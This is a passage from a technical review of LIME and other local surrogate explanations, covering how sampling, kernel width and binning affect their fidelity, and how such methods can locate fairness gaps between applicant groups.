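With the narrow kernel, people just above her bracket get most of the weight outside it. The average income is about 43,500 inside the bracket and 44,600 outside, so the bar chart shows her income counting against her. With the wide kernel, poorer people get more weight and the comparison reverses. At a width of about 6,900, the two averages are equal, and income disappears from the explanation even though the score depends on it. Garreau and von Luxburg produced the same effect in their ten-feature test by changing the width from 1 to 0.53, which removed the second feature from the explanation but kept the first. They note that this could happen by accident or by design.

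They also found that g's prediction for x itself is usually wrong, even though f is linear. The surrogate receives only the applicant's bracket, so its prediction converges to f's output for the average person in that bracket. At a width of 5,000, it scores her as if she earned 43,500, so her score is 1.5 points too low.

Some of this depends on their simplifications. In a follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), the same two researchers let each bracket have its own mean and spread, as LIME does. The kernel width then no longer affected the size of the weights and could not cancel a feature, but the choice of brackets still could. With training data spread evenly from −10 to 10 on each feature, a linear f had clear weights when they used four brackets and weights near zero on every feature when they used five. With five, the values in the middle bracket, which runs from −2 to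 2, average zero, as do the values in the other four together, so there is no contrast for a case in the middle bracket. With four, moving a case from −1 to 1 on a feature takes it across a bracket edge and changes the sign of that feature's weight, although f has not changed.

Researchers have similar results for text and images. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) gives a formula for the weights when the number of samples is large, and shows that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that the weights for a smooth f resemble integrated gradients summed over each patch. Integrated gradients average the slope of f along a path from a blank reference image to the actual one, so a patch's weight reflects how f treats partly erased images, which are "near" the original only in a loose sense.

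### Sampling around the boundary

A classifier's output may be flat around x and change abruptly some distance away. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) therefore argue that the samples should surround the nearest part of the decision boundary instead of x. Their method expands a sphere around x until it contains a case that f classifies differently, then samples evenly in a ball around that case and fits a linear g to those samples.

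They tested it against LIME with a measure that does not depend on how either method samples. After fitting g, they drew points evenly from a small ball around x and computed how well g separated the points that f puts in different classes. The score is an AUC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. On the data set of two interlocking crescents, LIME missed features that matter locally because features that matter across the whole data set hid them. Its straight boundaries for three scattered points all had slopes close to the overall trend of the data, and its score was lower in small balls than in large ones.

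Narrowing LIME's kernel raised its average score on the crescents from 0.89 to 0.96, close to the 0.97 of the new method, boundary sampling. It helped much less on four real data sets. On credit card defaults, LIME scored 0.67, LIME with the best narrower kernel 0.70 and boundary sampling 0.85. On the popularity of online news, the three scores were 0.64, 0.67 and 0.79, and on tennis matches the narrower kernel made LIME slightly worse. A narrower kernel only reweights samples LIME has already drawn from the whole space, so it cannot add points near the boundary where there were few.

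Sokol and colleagues object that Laugel and colleagues ran LIME without its brackets. This removes one of LIME's sources of locality, so the comparison is with a weakened version. The objection seems fair about the size of the gains, but the underlying problem remains. Sokol and colleagues themselves point out that a sampler must produce cases with noticeably different outputs before anyone can fit a meaningful g.

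Boundary sampling also explains something slightly different, namely what separates x from the nearest case with another outcome. The member of B with a score of 5.5 would be approved with half a point more or as a member of A. Which of these is nearer depends on how many points of score the analyst treats as equal to a change of group. If a change of group counts as one point, the search finds the boundary at a score of 6, and a ball of radius 0.3 around it contains only members of B, so the surrogate gives group no weight. Laugel and colleagues avoided this difficulty by keeping only the numerical features, but an analyst interested in fairness can't leave out group.

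### Three sources of error

A poor explanation may come from random variation between runs, from bias in the sampling scheme, or from a class G that is too limited to fit the local shape of f. Drawing more samples reduces only the random variation.

One can measure random variation by running the method repeatedly on the same x and comparing the resulting weights. In Garreau and von Luxburg's analysis, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. But kernel weighting makes the effective number of samples smaller than n because, as *Green LIME* notes, many samples lie so far from x that their kernel weight is barely above zero. In Garreau and von Luxburg's setting, if an applicant is average on every feature and the kernel is as wide as the spread of the data, 5,000 samples are equivalent to about 1,190 equally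 weighted ones with ten features, and to about 67 with thirty. Halving the kernel width reduces the ten-feature figure to 30.

Several variants of LIME target this randomness. S-LIME adjusts the number of samples as it runs, and DLIME replaces random draws with clusters of the training data. Fixing the random seed also makes every run identical, but it repeats the same error. Drawing more samples does not help when two components fit equally well and K allows only one, as in the example of the lender with two conditions.

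Bias from the sampling scheme remains even when n is very large. The weight of −1.1 on income above is an example, since a billion samples would only estimate it more precisely. Unrealistic inputs are another source of bias. *Regional Explanations* (2026) criticises LIME's usual sampling for ignoring the dependence between features, and shows that LIME struggles to detect the variables that matter locally in a piecewise-defined model. Sampling that ignores this dependence can produce a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. Sarpong and Commey describe f's output on such a case as extrapolation, because f's training data contained nothing like it.

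For images, a classifier's output can depend heavily on how LIME fills the patches it marks as absent. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) used a photograph to which the Inception network gave an 83% probability of "Eskimo dog", and hid every patch except the most important one. Filling each hidden patch with its average colour left the probability at 77%, partly because the outlines remained visible. Filling the hidden patches with black changed the network's top answer to "Siberian husky", at 59%.

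One can measure this bias by fitting the same kind of g with many samples under two sampling schemes and comparing the weights, or by scoring g on realistic cases not used to fit it. Scoring g only on the artificial cases used to fit it would hide the bias. MPS-LIME tries to generate more realistic samples by modelling dependence between features, and CALIME by estimating causal relations from a reference data set. Sarpong and Commey point out that any model that generates realistic inputs needs checking too.

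A limited class G leaves an error even with unlimited samples from an ideal scheme. This error can be measured by fitting the best g in G to a very large sample and calculating how much of f's variation remains unexplained. In the four-width table, the window from 4.5 to 6.5 leaves a third of the variation unexplained because a linear g cannot reproduce two sharp cut-offs. In the photograph, LIME assigned weights of 0.4 and 0.3 to the two most important patches, but showing both raised the probability of "Eskimo dog" by only four percentage points over showing the first alone. The patches largely duplicate each other, so no pair of additive weights can describe them well. The remedy is a richer G or a smaller neighbourhood. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's variants, attributes low fidelity to both poor sampling and too simple a surrogate, so a low fidelity score alone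 does not show which to fix.

A high score can also mislead. According to *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), a surrogate can be faithful on average over its neighbourhood but wrong on the cases that share the components it names, which are the cases the reader applies it to. For the lender with two conditions, the surrogate that uses only income predicts 0.67 for anyone with a high income and 0 for anyone else. It is exactly right for both combinations without a high income, where the lender always refuses, but wrong for both combinations with one, where the true outputs are 1 and 0. An approved applicant who reads "you got the loan because of your high income" is therefore in the half where the surrogate is wrong. In the paper's experiments, LIME beat the alternatives on average fidelity but not on the stricter test of fidelity on cases that share the named components.

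### Gains in 2025 and 2026

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) provides the most informative recent comparison for separating these errors. Its method, HF-LIME, changes LIME in two ways. It samples directly from the neighbourhood that the kernel defines, instead of sampling widely and reweighting. It also replaces the linear g with a piecewise linear one, whose slopes can change at chosen points. An earlier method, LEMON, changes only the sampling, so comparing all three methods shows roughly how much each change contributes.

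The comparison of LIME, LEMON and HF-LIME covered five tabular data sets with between 9 and 32 features, three kinds of black box and six kernel widths. It measured the root mean squared error between the surrogate g's output and the black box f's probability on 50,000 fresh points per neighbourhood. On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. On the credit data with a random forest, at LIME's default width, the errors were 0.320 for LIME, 0.145 for LEMON and 0.090 for HF-LIME. With a neural network, they were 0.650, 0.321 and 0.308, so nearly all of HF-LIME's improvement over LIME in that case came from the sampling.

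Some of LIME's errors in these tests are too large to result from a limited G alone. On the breast cancer data with a neural network, LIME's error at its default width was 0.985. Because f outputs a probability, a surrogate that always returned 0.5, which is a linear model, would have an error of at most 0.5. LIME's samples must have led it far from the best linear fit. In the same setting, LEMON had an error of 0.228 with a linear surrogate, and HF-LIME had an error of 0.287. Shrestha and colleagues report that HF-LIME is also more stable, but they measured how much its error varied between cases, not how much an explanation changed between runs.

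*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea of sampling at the boundary. It takes 150 points close to x and pushes each one just far enough to change f's decision, using techniques that attackers use to fool classifiers. It then pushes each altered point back until the decision reverts. The two points in each resulting pair lie close to the boundary, on opposite sides, and ABLE fits a logistic regression to these pairs. Over six tabular data sets and three types of neural network, the average R² was 0.906 for ABLE and 0.502 for LIME. The largest difference was on Covertype, a forest-cover data set, where ABLE scored 0.972 and LIME 0.026 for one network.

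These figures probably overstate the improvement. Khadka and colleagues scored each method on points from its own neighbourhood, and the four-width table shows that changing the neighbourhood can move R² from 0.67 to 1. The version of ABLE that scored 0.906 needs the gradients of f, so it does not treat f as a black box. The version that only queries f averaged 0.831. LIME did better on the Adult census data with one of the networks, scoring 0.946 against 0.874 for the best version of ABLE. To test stability, Khadka and colleagues added a little noise to x and checked whether the five most important features stayed the same. This measures sensitivity to the input rather than variation between runs.

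A third approach keeps LIME's sampling and changes G. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* uses trees whose splits are gradual instead of sharp, fitted like a small neural network. The black box was a neural network with four hidden layers, and the paper did measure repeated runs, by the cosine similarity of their weights (1 means the same proportions every time). Some of its results on eight data sets:

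| Data set | R², linear g | R², ordinary tree | R², neural tree | Similarity between runs, linear g | Similarity between runs, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |

On California Housing, the linear surrogate gave almost the same explanation every time but missed about 70% of the variation in f, so agreement between runs is not evidence of fidelity. The richer class was not always better, since the linear g clearly outperformed it on Ames Housing. On Digits, the neural tree reduced the error from a limited G but increased the random variation, as often happens when a model becomes more flexible.

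All three studies used tabular data and left images to future work. Some of the tables were long (Covertype has 581,012 rows), but none in the first two studies had more than 54 features. Sokol and Flach's LIMEtree, which uses a decision tree as the surrogate and models several classes at once, provides evidence from images. On 100 ImageNet photographs, its squared error for the network's top class was 0.0069, compared with 0.0343 for a version of LIME with no limit on the number of patches. A tree deep enough to give every combination of patches its own leaf had no error, but ten patches already need 1,024 leaves, so such a tree is closer to a lookup table than to an explanation. The test also covered only versions of each photograph with patches blacked out, so it did not measure fidelity on ordinary pictures. LIME also has variants for graphs, time series and survival models, but running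 on a new kind of data does not show that a method is faithful there.

Because so much depends on the set-up, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item reporting checklist in July 2026. For a LIME explanation, the most relevant items are what counts as a feature, the distribution of the perturbed samples, the number of samples and the random seeds, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the failures the setting is prone to. They present the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It would have made several of the comparisons above easier to interpret, but it does not require competing methods to be scored on the same points, so a researcher could complete all ten items and still report a gain in fidelity that comes from an easier neighbourhood.

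## From explaining a prediction to explaining a gap between groups

A local surrogate can explain why the member of group B with a score of 5.5 was refused, even if its weights depend on how the analyst sets up the method. The example lender's positive-rate gap of 10 percentage points is M(f, D), where M is a fairness measure and D is the population of applicants. LIME alters an application and queries f again, but M takes a whole population and returns one number, so there is no case x to alter and no neighbourhood to sample from.

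### A target that depends on the population

Suppose the example lender opens a branch in a second town, where nobody scores between 5 and 6 and both groups' scores are spread evenly over the rest of the range. The lender keeps its two cut-offs. It approves four ninths of each group, so the gap is zero, although f has not changed.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) builds this dependence into its definition. Its measure is the largest difference in average output between any two groups. If f treats two groups very differently in a region where almost nobody applies, the measure hardly changes. An explanation of M can therefore refer to the classifier, the applicants or both.

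A literal version of LIME for M would alter the population instead of the application. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this, though its focus is changes over time more than fairness. It explains why a model's average prediction differs between two populations in terms of proportions, such as the share of applicants in work, or the share of those in work who earn under $50,000. In one example, the average predicted house price is $60,400 higher in high-income parts of California than in low-income parts. Two proportions account for over half of the difference: a larger share of houses in high-income areas have over six rooms, and a smaller share of those houses have more than one bedroom. If the two populations were groups B and A and the model returned 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal, the same calculation would explain a positive-rate gap.

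### Four tasks

"Explaining the gap" can mean at least four things, and each has a different answer for the example lender.

| Task | What it produces | Answer for the example lender |
|---|---|---|
| Showing reliance | Whether f's output depends on the protected attribute | Yes: at a score of 5.5, a member of A gets the loan and a member of B does not |
| Dividing the gap | A share of M for each feature, with the shares adding up to M | 10 points for group, 0 for score |
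| Matching the gap | A simple model g with M(g, D) = M(f, D) | Any readable rule that approves 50% of A and 40% of B |
| Locating the gap | A description of the applicants among whom the groups fare differently | Those with scores between 5 and 6 |

One pair of applications is enough to show that a lender relies on group, but not how much that reliance matters. A lender with cut-offs of 5 and 5.01 for the two groups relies on group, as the example lender does, but its gap is a tenth of a percentage point. LimeOut, a method built on LIME, pools local weights from many cases to look for reliance.

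Shapley decompositions divide the gap among the features. Each feature's share is the average of what it adds to the gap over all the orders in which the features could enter the calculation. For the example lender, it is correct to attribute 10 points to group, but readers can't tell from this that only people with scores between 5 and 6 are affected.

Matching the gap is a weak requirement on its own. For example, a surrogate that approves members of A above 5 and members of B *below* 4 approves 50% of A and 40% of B. Its gap is exactly right, but it gives the wrong decision to 80% of group B. A surrogate can also agree with f on nearly every applicant and still fail to reproduce the gap, which is a case of fairness mismatch.

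All four tasks concern the fairness of f. A separate line of research concerns the fairness of the explanations, or whether one group gets worse explanations than another. Fragkathoulas and colleagues mention comparisons of fidelity, stability and sparsity between protected and non-protected groups. In *GESD*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) measure how much the stability of explanations differs between groups, and train models to reduce that difference along with differences in outcomes. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) looks at hybrid systems, in which a readable model decides some cases and a black box decides the rest. It measures the largest difference between groups in the share of cases the readable model decides. If that model decided 80% of applications from A and 60% from B, the disparity would be 20 percentage points, whatever the approval rates were. A lender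 could explain its decisions equally well to both groups while favouring A, or approve both groups at the same rate but give good explanations only to A.

### Why not simply compute the gap?

A method that only recovers the size of M is redundant for anyone who can calculate it by subtraction. This objection is valid and rules out some proposals, but it does not apply to methods that identify the source of the gap or where it occurs. The source affects the remedy. The example lender could close its gap by changing a single number in its rule. A lender with one cut-off and lower scores in group B would have to start treating equal scores differently, or find out why the scores differ.

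The subtraction also requires someone to have chosen the groups. In *Revealing Unfair Models by Mining Interpretable Evidence*, Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2022) point out that the standard toolkits compute fairness measures only for groups or attributes that the user supplies. If a model's outcomes are worst for young women in one region, an analyst who compares men with women may find only a small gap.

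Regulators and auditors, like applicants, may lack information. A regulator may have the full record of decisions but no way to query f. It can then compute M but cannot test what would have happened to the same person in another group. An outside auditor may be able to query f with invented applications but have no list of real applicants. That auditor cannot compute M but can still map where f treats the groups differently.

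Locating the gap doesn't always require a surrogate either. For the example lender, a table of approval rates with one row per point of score would show 100% for one group against 0% for the other between 5 and 6, and equal rates everywhere else. A table becomes impractical when there are many features. Ten features with five brackets each make almost ten million cells, most of them empty, and somebody has to decide which to look at. Fitting a simple model is a way to search these cells.

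### A surrogate for the difference in treatment

Locating the gap is the task most like LIME's own, provided there is a function with a value for each applicant. An obvious candidate is the difference in treatment,

Δ(x) = f(x, A) − f(x, B),

where x now stands for everything in the application except the group. To compute it, the analyst submits the same application twice, once as a member of A and once as a member of B. Δ(x) is 1 if only the A version gets the loan, −1 if only the B version does, and 0 if both get the same decision. With Δ in the place of f, LIME's objective becomes

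ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(Δ, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ].

This substitution is derived from Ribeiro and colleagues' definition, but they did not propose it. The results below for the example lender come from arithmetic, not an experiment.

The same method can explain a gap between groups, except that every sample requires two queries instead of one. With a proximity kernel around one applicant, the surrogate describes how treatment differs for people like her. To describe the gap across the population, the analyst would drop the kernel and give equal weight to a sample of real applicants. The surrogate is then global, although the function it approximates is zero for most people.

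For the example lender, Δ is 1 for scores between 5 and 6 and 0 elsewhere. A decision tree with two levels represents this exactly:

- score of 5 or less: no difference
- score above 5 and up to 6: A gets the loan and B does not
- score above 6: no difference

Growing a tree the usual way, one split at a time, would find it. The best first split is at 5, which leaves an average difference of 0 below and 0.2 above. The next split is at 6.

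A linear surrogate does badly. The least-squares line over the whole range of scores is

g(score) = 0.07 + 0.006 × score,

which rises from 0.07 at a score of 0 to 0.13 at a score of 10. A reader would conclude that everyone in group B suffers a small disadvantage, slightly larger for the better applicants. In fact a tenth of them lose the loan outright and the decision is the same for everyone else. The line's R² is about 0.003, so a fidelity check would expose it. A check on the gap would not. The line's average is 0.10, the same as the average of Δ, because a least-squares fit with a constant always preserves the average.

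A line still explains Δ poorly when the window is narrower. For the refused applicant at 5.5, with a window of one point on either side, the best line is flat at 0.5 and gives score a local weight of zero, although Δ depends only on score. The same window gives a slope of +0.56 for someone at 4.5 and −0.56 for someone at 6.5, but these slopes only reflect the direction in which the band lies.

The tree succeeds partly because the example suits it. If the lender's score is a weighted sum of income and debt, and the analyst sees only income and debt, the band between 5 and 6 becomes a diagonal strip. A tree that splits on one feature at a time can only approximate the strip with steps, and may need many of them. Narrow bands are also a problem. If the cut-offs were 5 and 5.1, about 50 applicants in a sample of 5,000 would fall between them, and a tree that required at least 100 applicants in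 every leaf could not isolate them.

Mapping Δ can also reveal unequal treatment that M does not capture. Suppose a lender's cut-off score for small loans is 5 for group A and 6 for group B, and the reverse for large loans. If half of each group applies for each loan size, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10 within each group and loan size, the gap is zero. A tree that splits first on loan size would still find the band between 5 and 6 for each size, where the two groups are treated differently.

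Two published methods come close to a surrogate of Δ. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) fits a decision tree to the cases on which two models disagree, and controls the tree's size by setting a minimum number of samples per leaf. Using "f with everyone in A" and "f with everyone in B" as the two models gives nearly the construction above. However, disagreement has no sign, so the tree alone would not show which group the lender of small and large loans favours in each band.

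The closer precedent is an older paper, *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis* (Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues, 2016), which aims to describe who suffers discrimination in a record of past decisions. There was no classifier to query, so the method compares each person with neighbours, meaning people with similar values on everything except the group and the decision. A person's discrimination score is the share of protected neighbours who were refused minus the share of unprotected neighbours who were. Because even close neighbours can differ in ways that matter, the method gives more weight to unprotected neighbours whose characteristics are typical of the protected group. It then fits a regression tree to the scores of the refused members of the protected group. A branch that ends in a high value describes a context of discrimination, such as a region or a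 type of job.

On the example lender's records, this should find roughly the right band, but its edges will be imprecise because the neighbours of someone at 5.1 include people below 5. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that a high score may also reflect something missing from the record. Querying f twice avoids that problem because the two applications differ only in group. However, some of the altered applications may combine traits that few real people have.

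### What changing only the group leaves out

If a lender never asks for an applicant's group, Δ = 0 for every applicant, because its classifier has no group input to change. The gap between groups can still be large, as it was for the classifier that Papanikou and colleagues retrained without the sex column. A surrogate of Δ for that classifier would be zero everywhere.

The reason is that changing the group on the form leaves the proxies alone. A woman's application resubmitted as a man's still contains her occupation, her hours and her marital status. A short identity shows how much this omits:

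gap = (average of Δ over group B) + (share of A approved − share of B that A's rule would approve).

The first term is the difference in treatment. The second compares the two groups under a single rule, so it measures how the applicants differ in the features that the rule uses. Three lenders show how the terms can vary:

| Lender | Gap | Difference in treatment | Difference between applicants |
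|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs 5 and 6, scores from 0 to 10 in both groups | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Cut-off 5 for everyone, B's scores from 0 to 8.3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Cut-offs 5 and 6, B's scores from 0 to 8 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The even split in the last row depends partly on which group the analyst averages Δ over. If the analyst uses group A instead of group B, the treatment term is 10 points and the remainder is 15.

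Surrogate trees like those of Bewley and colleagues have the opposite weakness. They are grown to minimise the unexplained part of the difference between two populations, which comes from leaves where the model's average output differs between the populations. For the lender with a single cut-off, a tree that splits on score at 5 explains the whole gap, because 50% of A and 40% of B are above the cut-off. For the example lender, a tree that splits only on score explains none of the gap, because the groups have the same scores and the whole difference arises inside the leaves. An analyst who does not know which kind of lender she has would need both trees.

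Other researchers draw the same distinction with counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to a case that would alter its decision. Fragkathoulas and colleagues describe one such method, PreCoF, in which bias counts as explicit when changing the protected attribute alone would turn a refusal into an approval. To look for implicit bias, PreCoF retrains the model without the attribute and compares which other features would have to change in each group. Retraining requires access to the training process, which an outside auditor seldom has.

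A more ambitious alternative is to change the applicant's group along with everything that follows from it. A woman's application resubmitted as a man's would then list the occupation and hours she would have had as a man. Counterfactual fairness, a definition of fairness for individuals, requires the decision to be the same for both applications. To check this, we need a causal model of how group membership affects people's lives, which queries to f cannot provide.

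### Bias probes

In September 2026, Ajarra and Basu proposed an audit made up of cross-group queries, which compare real people instead of imaginary ones. In each query, the auditor submits one person from each of two groups, and the model's owner returns only the difference between the two decisions, which is 1 if only the first person got the favourable outcome, −1 if only the second did, and 0 for a tie. The auditor cannot tell whether a tie was two approvals or two refusals. A bias probe is a function that predicts these differences, so it is a surrogate for comparisons between people instead of for f.

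The average difference over all pairs is the positive-rate gap. It does not depend on how the auditor pairs people, provided that the members of each group are representative. With random pairs from the example lender, A alone gets the loan in 30% of pairs (0.5 × 0.6) and B alone in 20% (0.5 × 0.4), so the gap is 10 percentage points. The lender with one cut-off and lower scores in group B has the same approval rates, so it has the same percentages. Unlike Δ, this comparison captures the effect of proxies, because the two people differ in their proxies as well as in their group.

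To learn a probe, the auditor starts with a set of candidates and draws pairs at random. If all the remaining candidates predict the same answer for a pair, the auditor skips it. Otherwise the auditor sends the query and discards the candidates that were wrong. Ajarra and Basu prove that the resulting probe is wrong on at most a chosen share of pairs, with a probability the auditor chooses in advance.

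The number of queries this takes depends on how finely the candidates can differ. The measure of this is the size of the largest set of pairs in which, for each pair, some candidate differs from a common reference on that pair alone. If this size is infinite, selective querying has no general guarantee. If it is finite, the number of queries grows only logarithmically with the precision the auditor demands, whereas estimating the gap by sampling decisions takes four times as many queries to halve the error. Ajarra and Basu also show that for some problems learning a probe is strictly easier than reconstructing f.

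The guarantee holds only if the candidates include the correct probe, and for a real black box nobody can be sure that they do. It also limits errors only across all pairs taken together, so the permitted errors could all fall in one small region. That is tolerable for estimating a total, but less so for identifying where the total comes from.

To locate the gap, Ajarra and Basu average the differences over pairs with given values of one feature, such as all pairs of a man earning 30,000 and a woman earning 50,000. These averages form a surface for each feature, which they can plot. They rank features by the 90th percentile of the surface's absolute height.

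They tested the method on linear models, random forests and neural networks, using three data sets: COMPAS (records of criminal defendants), German Credit with four groups, and Student (school pupils). After 1,000 queries, their estimates of the gap were generally much more accurate than those of two simpler audits, although reconstruction was essentially exact whenever it identified the model. On COMPAS with a linear model, their error was 0.00002, compared with 0.00005 for an earlier method. Both errors are far too small to concern a regulator, so the surfaces are the more interesting result.

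On COMPAS, the estimated disparities varied with the number of prior arrests and were larger for non-Caucasian people with several arrests. On Student, past failures and time spent going out were associated with larger disparities between girls and boys, and the disparity was larger for girls. Having a more educated father was associated with larger disparities for boys.

Ajarra and Basu warn against reading these results as feature importance or as causal effects, and the example lender shows why. If a member of A who scores 7 is paired with a member of B who scores 4, the difference is 1, but any sensible lender would approve the first and refuse the second. The surface for score has a height of 1 for half of all pairs, although Δ is nonzero for only a tenth of scores. If both groups had a fair, equal cut-off of 5, the gap would disappear, but half of all pairs would still have a height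 of 1, and the 90th percentile would still be 1. A feature can therefore reach the top of the ranking merely because it predicts the decision well. Prior arrests are a likely example in a model of reoffending.

The diagonal of each surface, where the two people have the same value, provides better evidence. At equal scores of 5.5, the difference is 1 for the example lender and 0 for the lender with one cut-off for everyone. If a single feature decides the outcome, the diagonal equals Δ. If several features matter, two people who match on one can still differ on the others, so high values on the diagonal can again reflect both treatment and proxies. Separating the two would require pairs matched on many features at once, and Qureshi and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their neighbours.

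### Locating gaps without a surrogate

*FairLens* (Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues, 2021) audits a neural network that predicts a hospital patient's next diagnoses from earlier ones, using records of patients who had been in intensive care in Boston. It divides the records by age, ethnicity, sex and type of insurance, alone and in combination, which gives 340 groups. To find the problem group, it measures how far the mix of predicted diagnoses in each group is from the mix of actual ones, and ranks the groups by the result. This requires true outcomes, which a hospital has in its archives.

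Most of the groups at the top of the ranking were patients over 65. One group that stood out was Asian patients over 65, with 286 visits, for whom the network predicted heart valve disorders too rarely. Results for small groups vary a good deal by chance, so Panigutti and colleagues compared each group with random samples of the same size and flagged groups above the 95th percentile. The precaution is sensible, but about 17 of the 340 groups would be flagged even if age, ethnicity, sex and insurance made no difference.

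In a test with a known answer, they removed 90% of the patients in one insurance category from the training data. That category rose from second to first in the ranking by insurance, but its standard accuracy measures barely changed.

Only the locating step works without an explainer. To explain the missed heart valve disorders, FairLens fitted a local rule to each of the 19 misdiagnosed patients and merged them into 5 rules. One short rule, that the record of the last visit contained no atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), covered 13 of the patients. Another had eleven conditions, including a history of colonic polyps, and covered five. A doctor might learn something from the first rule, but the second looks more like a description of five people than a reason for the errors. Panigutti and colleagues say that the method cannot trace a bias to its origin in the data or the algorithm.

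An analyst can also let a program choose the groups. Bajaj and colleagues search for the set of people with the largest shortfall in favourable decisions compared with everyone else, and then describe that set with a small decision tree. They require that a simple boundary on a few sensitive attributes separate the group from the rest, because otherwise the search would return all refused applicants, who have the largest possible shortfall. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) searches for subgroups in which a model performs differently. Unlike earlier tools, it handles continuous features such as age without sorting them into brackets, so the choice of brackets cannot distort the result.

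Group counterfactual explanations describe what would have to change for a model to approve the people it refused. *FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2025) looks for a small set of approved cases to serve as targets for a whole group. The method links each person in the data to similar people they could feasibly come to resemble, so no link requires changing race or growing younger. A target covers a refused person if a chain of these links leads from the person to the target. The method reports how many targets a group needs and how far its members would have to move to reach them.

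On the Adult data, covering everyone with an unfavourable prediction took 9 targets for women, with a largest distance of 0.93, and 12 targets for men, with a largest distance of 1.04. Within each sex, Black people had the largest distances. Relationship status often had to change for women but rarely for men, for whom education and occupation mattered more.

By these figures men are worse off, although classifiers trained on this data set tend to favour them. Both can be true because the gap counts everyone, while the counterfactuals cover only people with an unfavourable prediction. The figures are also fragile, because a single unusual man can set the largest distance, and a group may need more targets either because its members vary more or because they have more difficulty getting a favourable prediction. FACEGroup also left out people with no feasible route to a favourable prediction,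 who may be the worst off.

Even so, distances can show a disadvantage that Δ misses. The example lender refuses a member of B with a score of 1 and would also refuse her if she were in group A, so her Δ is zero. But she needs five more points to get a loan, and in group A she would need only four. Every other refused member of B also needs one more point than they would in group A. On average, the refused members of A are 2.5 points short and those of B are 3 points short. The tree correctly places the lost loans between 5 and 6, but the higher cut-off also affects people well below that band, who would notice it only when they tried to improve their scores.

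## Averaging individual explanations by group

LIME explains one applicant at a time, but an auditor can run it on several hundred applicants and average the local weights within each group to get a group profile. If sex counts in favour of men and against women, or if marital status matters far more for one sex than for the other, the auditor may suspect that the model is unfair. What the averages mean depends on whose explanations are included and how the analyst treats the signs of the weights.

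### Picking a few explanations to read

Ribeiro and colleagues began with a reader who has limited time. Someone deciding whether to trust a model will not read thousands of explanations, so they set a budget of B explanations and looked for the B that together show the most. Their method, submodular pick, uses a table with one row for each explained case and one column for each component. The entry W_ij is the size of component j's local weight in the explanation of case i, ignoring its sign. The importance of a component across the whole table is

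I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij),

and the coverage of a set V of cases is

c(V) = the sum of I_j over every component j that has a nonzero weight in at least one explanation in V.

A component counts only once, so an explanation that repeats an earlier one adds nothing. Finding the set with the greatest coverage is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large problem quickly. Submodular pick instead builds the set greedily, adding at each step the case that raises coverage most. Coverage is submodular, meaning that the gain from adding a given case never increases as the set grows. The greedy set therefore always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

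Here is a small invented example, in which every weight listed has size 1:

| Applicant | Components in the explanation |
|---|---|
| 1 | income, debt |
| 2 | income, debt |
| 3 | income, group |
| 4 | years in job |
| 5 | years in job |

Income has an importance of √3 = 1.73, debt and years in job each have √2 = 1.41, and group has 1. The greedy method starts with applicant 1, whose coverage is 3.15. Applicant 2 would then add nothing, applicant 3 would add 1 and applicant 4 would add 1.41. With a budget of two explanations, the auditor reads those for applicants 1 and 4 and doesn't learn that the model uses group. The same could happen with the example lender, where group changes the decision for only a tenth of applicants. Submodular pick also ignores which group each applicant belongs to, so all the explanations it selects could be for applicants in group A.

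The method worked well for its original purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers to choose between the classifier that used header words to tell "Christianity" from "Atheism" and one trained after the researchers had removed many of the words that would not generalise. The second classifier was less accurate on held-out messages (88.6% against 94.0%) but more accurate on web pages (69.0% against 57.3%), so anyone relying on held-out accuracy, the usual test, would have chosen the one that generalised worse.

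Each worker saw six messages, with six-word explanations from the two classifiers side by side. The explanations came from either LIME or a greedy method of removing words, and the messages were chosen either by submodular pick or at random, giving four settings with 100 workers each. Workers were good at finding the better classifier in all four settings. Submodular pick improved their choices greatly, and they chose better with LIME than with the greedy method however the messages were chosen. Submodular pick also worked better than random choice in the test where workers repaired a classifier. With random messages, they deleted 157 words instead of about 200, and the repaired classifiers did worse on the web pages.

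Both tasks involved finding faults anywhere in a model, so varied examples were more useful than typical ones. Comparing groups requires typical members of each group, so a random sample is better.

### LimeOut

Bhargava, Couceiro and Napoli (2020), in *LimeOut*, used pooled explanations both to test a classifier for process fairness and to repair it. The user first lists the features that a model should not rely on. LimeOut then works as follows:

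1. Explain the cases that submodular pick selects, pool their local weights, and rank the features by the size of the pooled weight.
2. If features on the user's list appear in the top ten, treat the classifier as unfair.
3. Retrain the classifier without each of these flagged features in turn, and once more without all of them.
4. Average the probabilities from the retrained classifiers.

With i flagged features there are i + 1 retrained classifiers, and the new model's probability for a case x is

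P_final(x) = [P₁(x) + … + P_i(x) + P_all(x)] / (i + 1).

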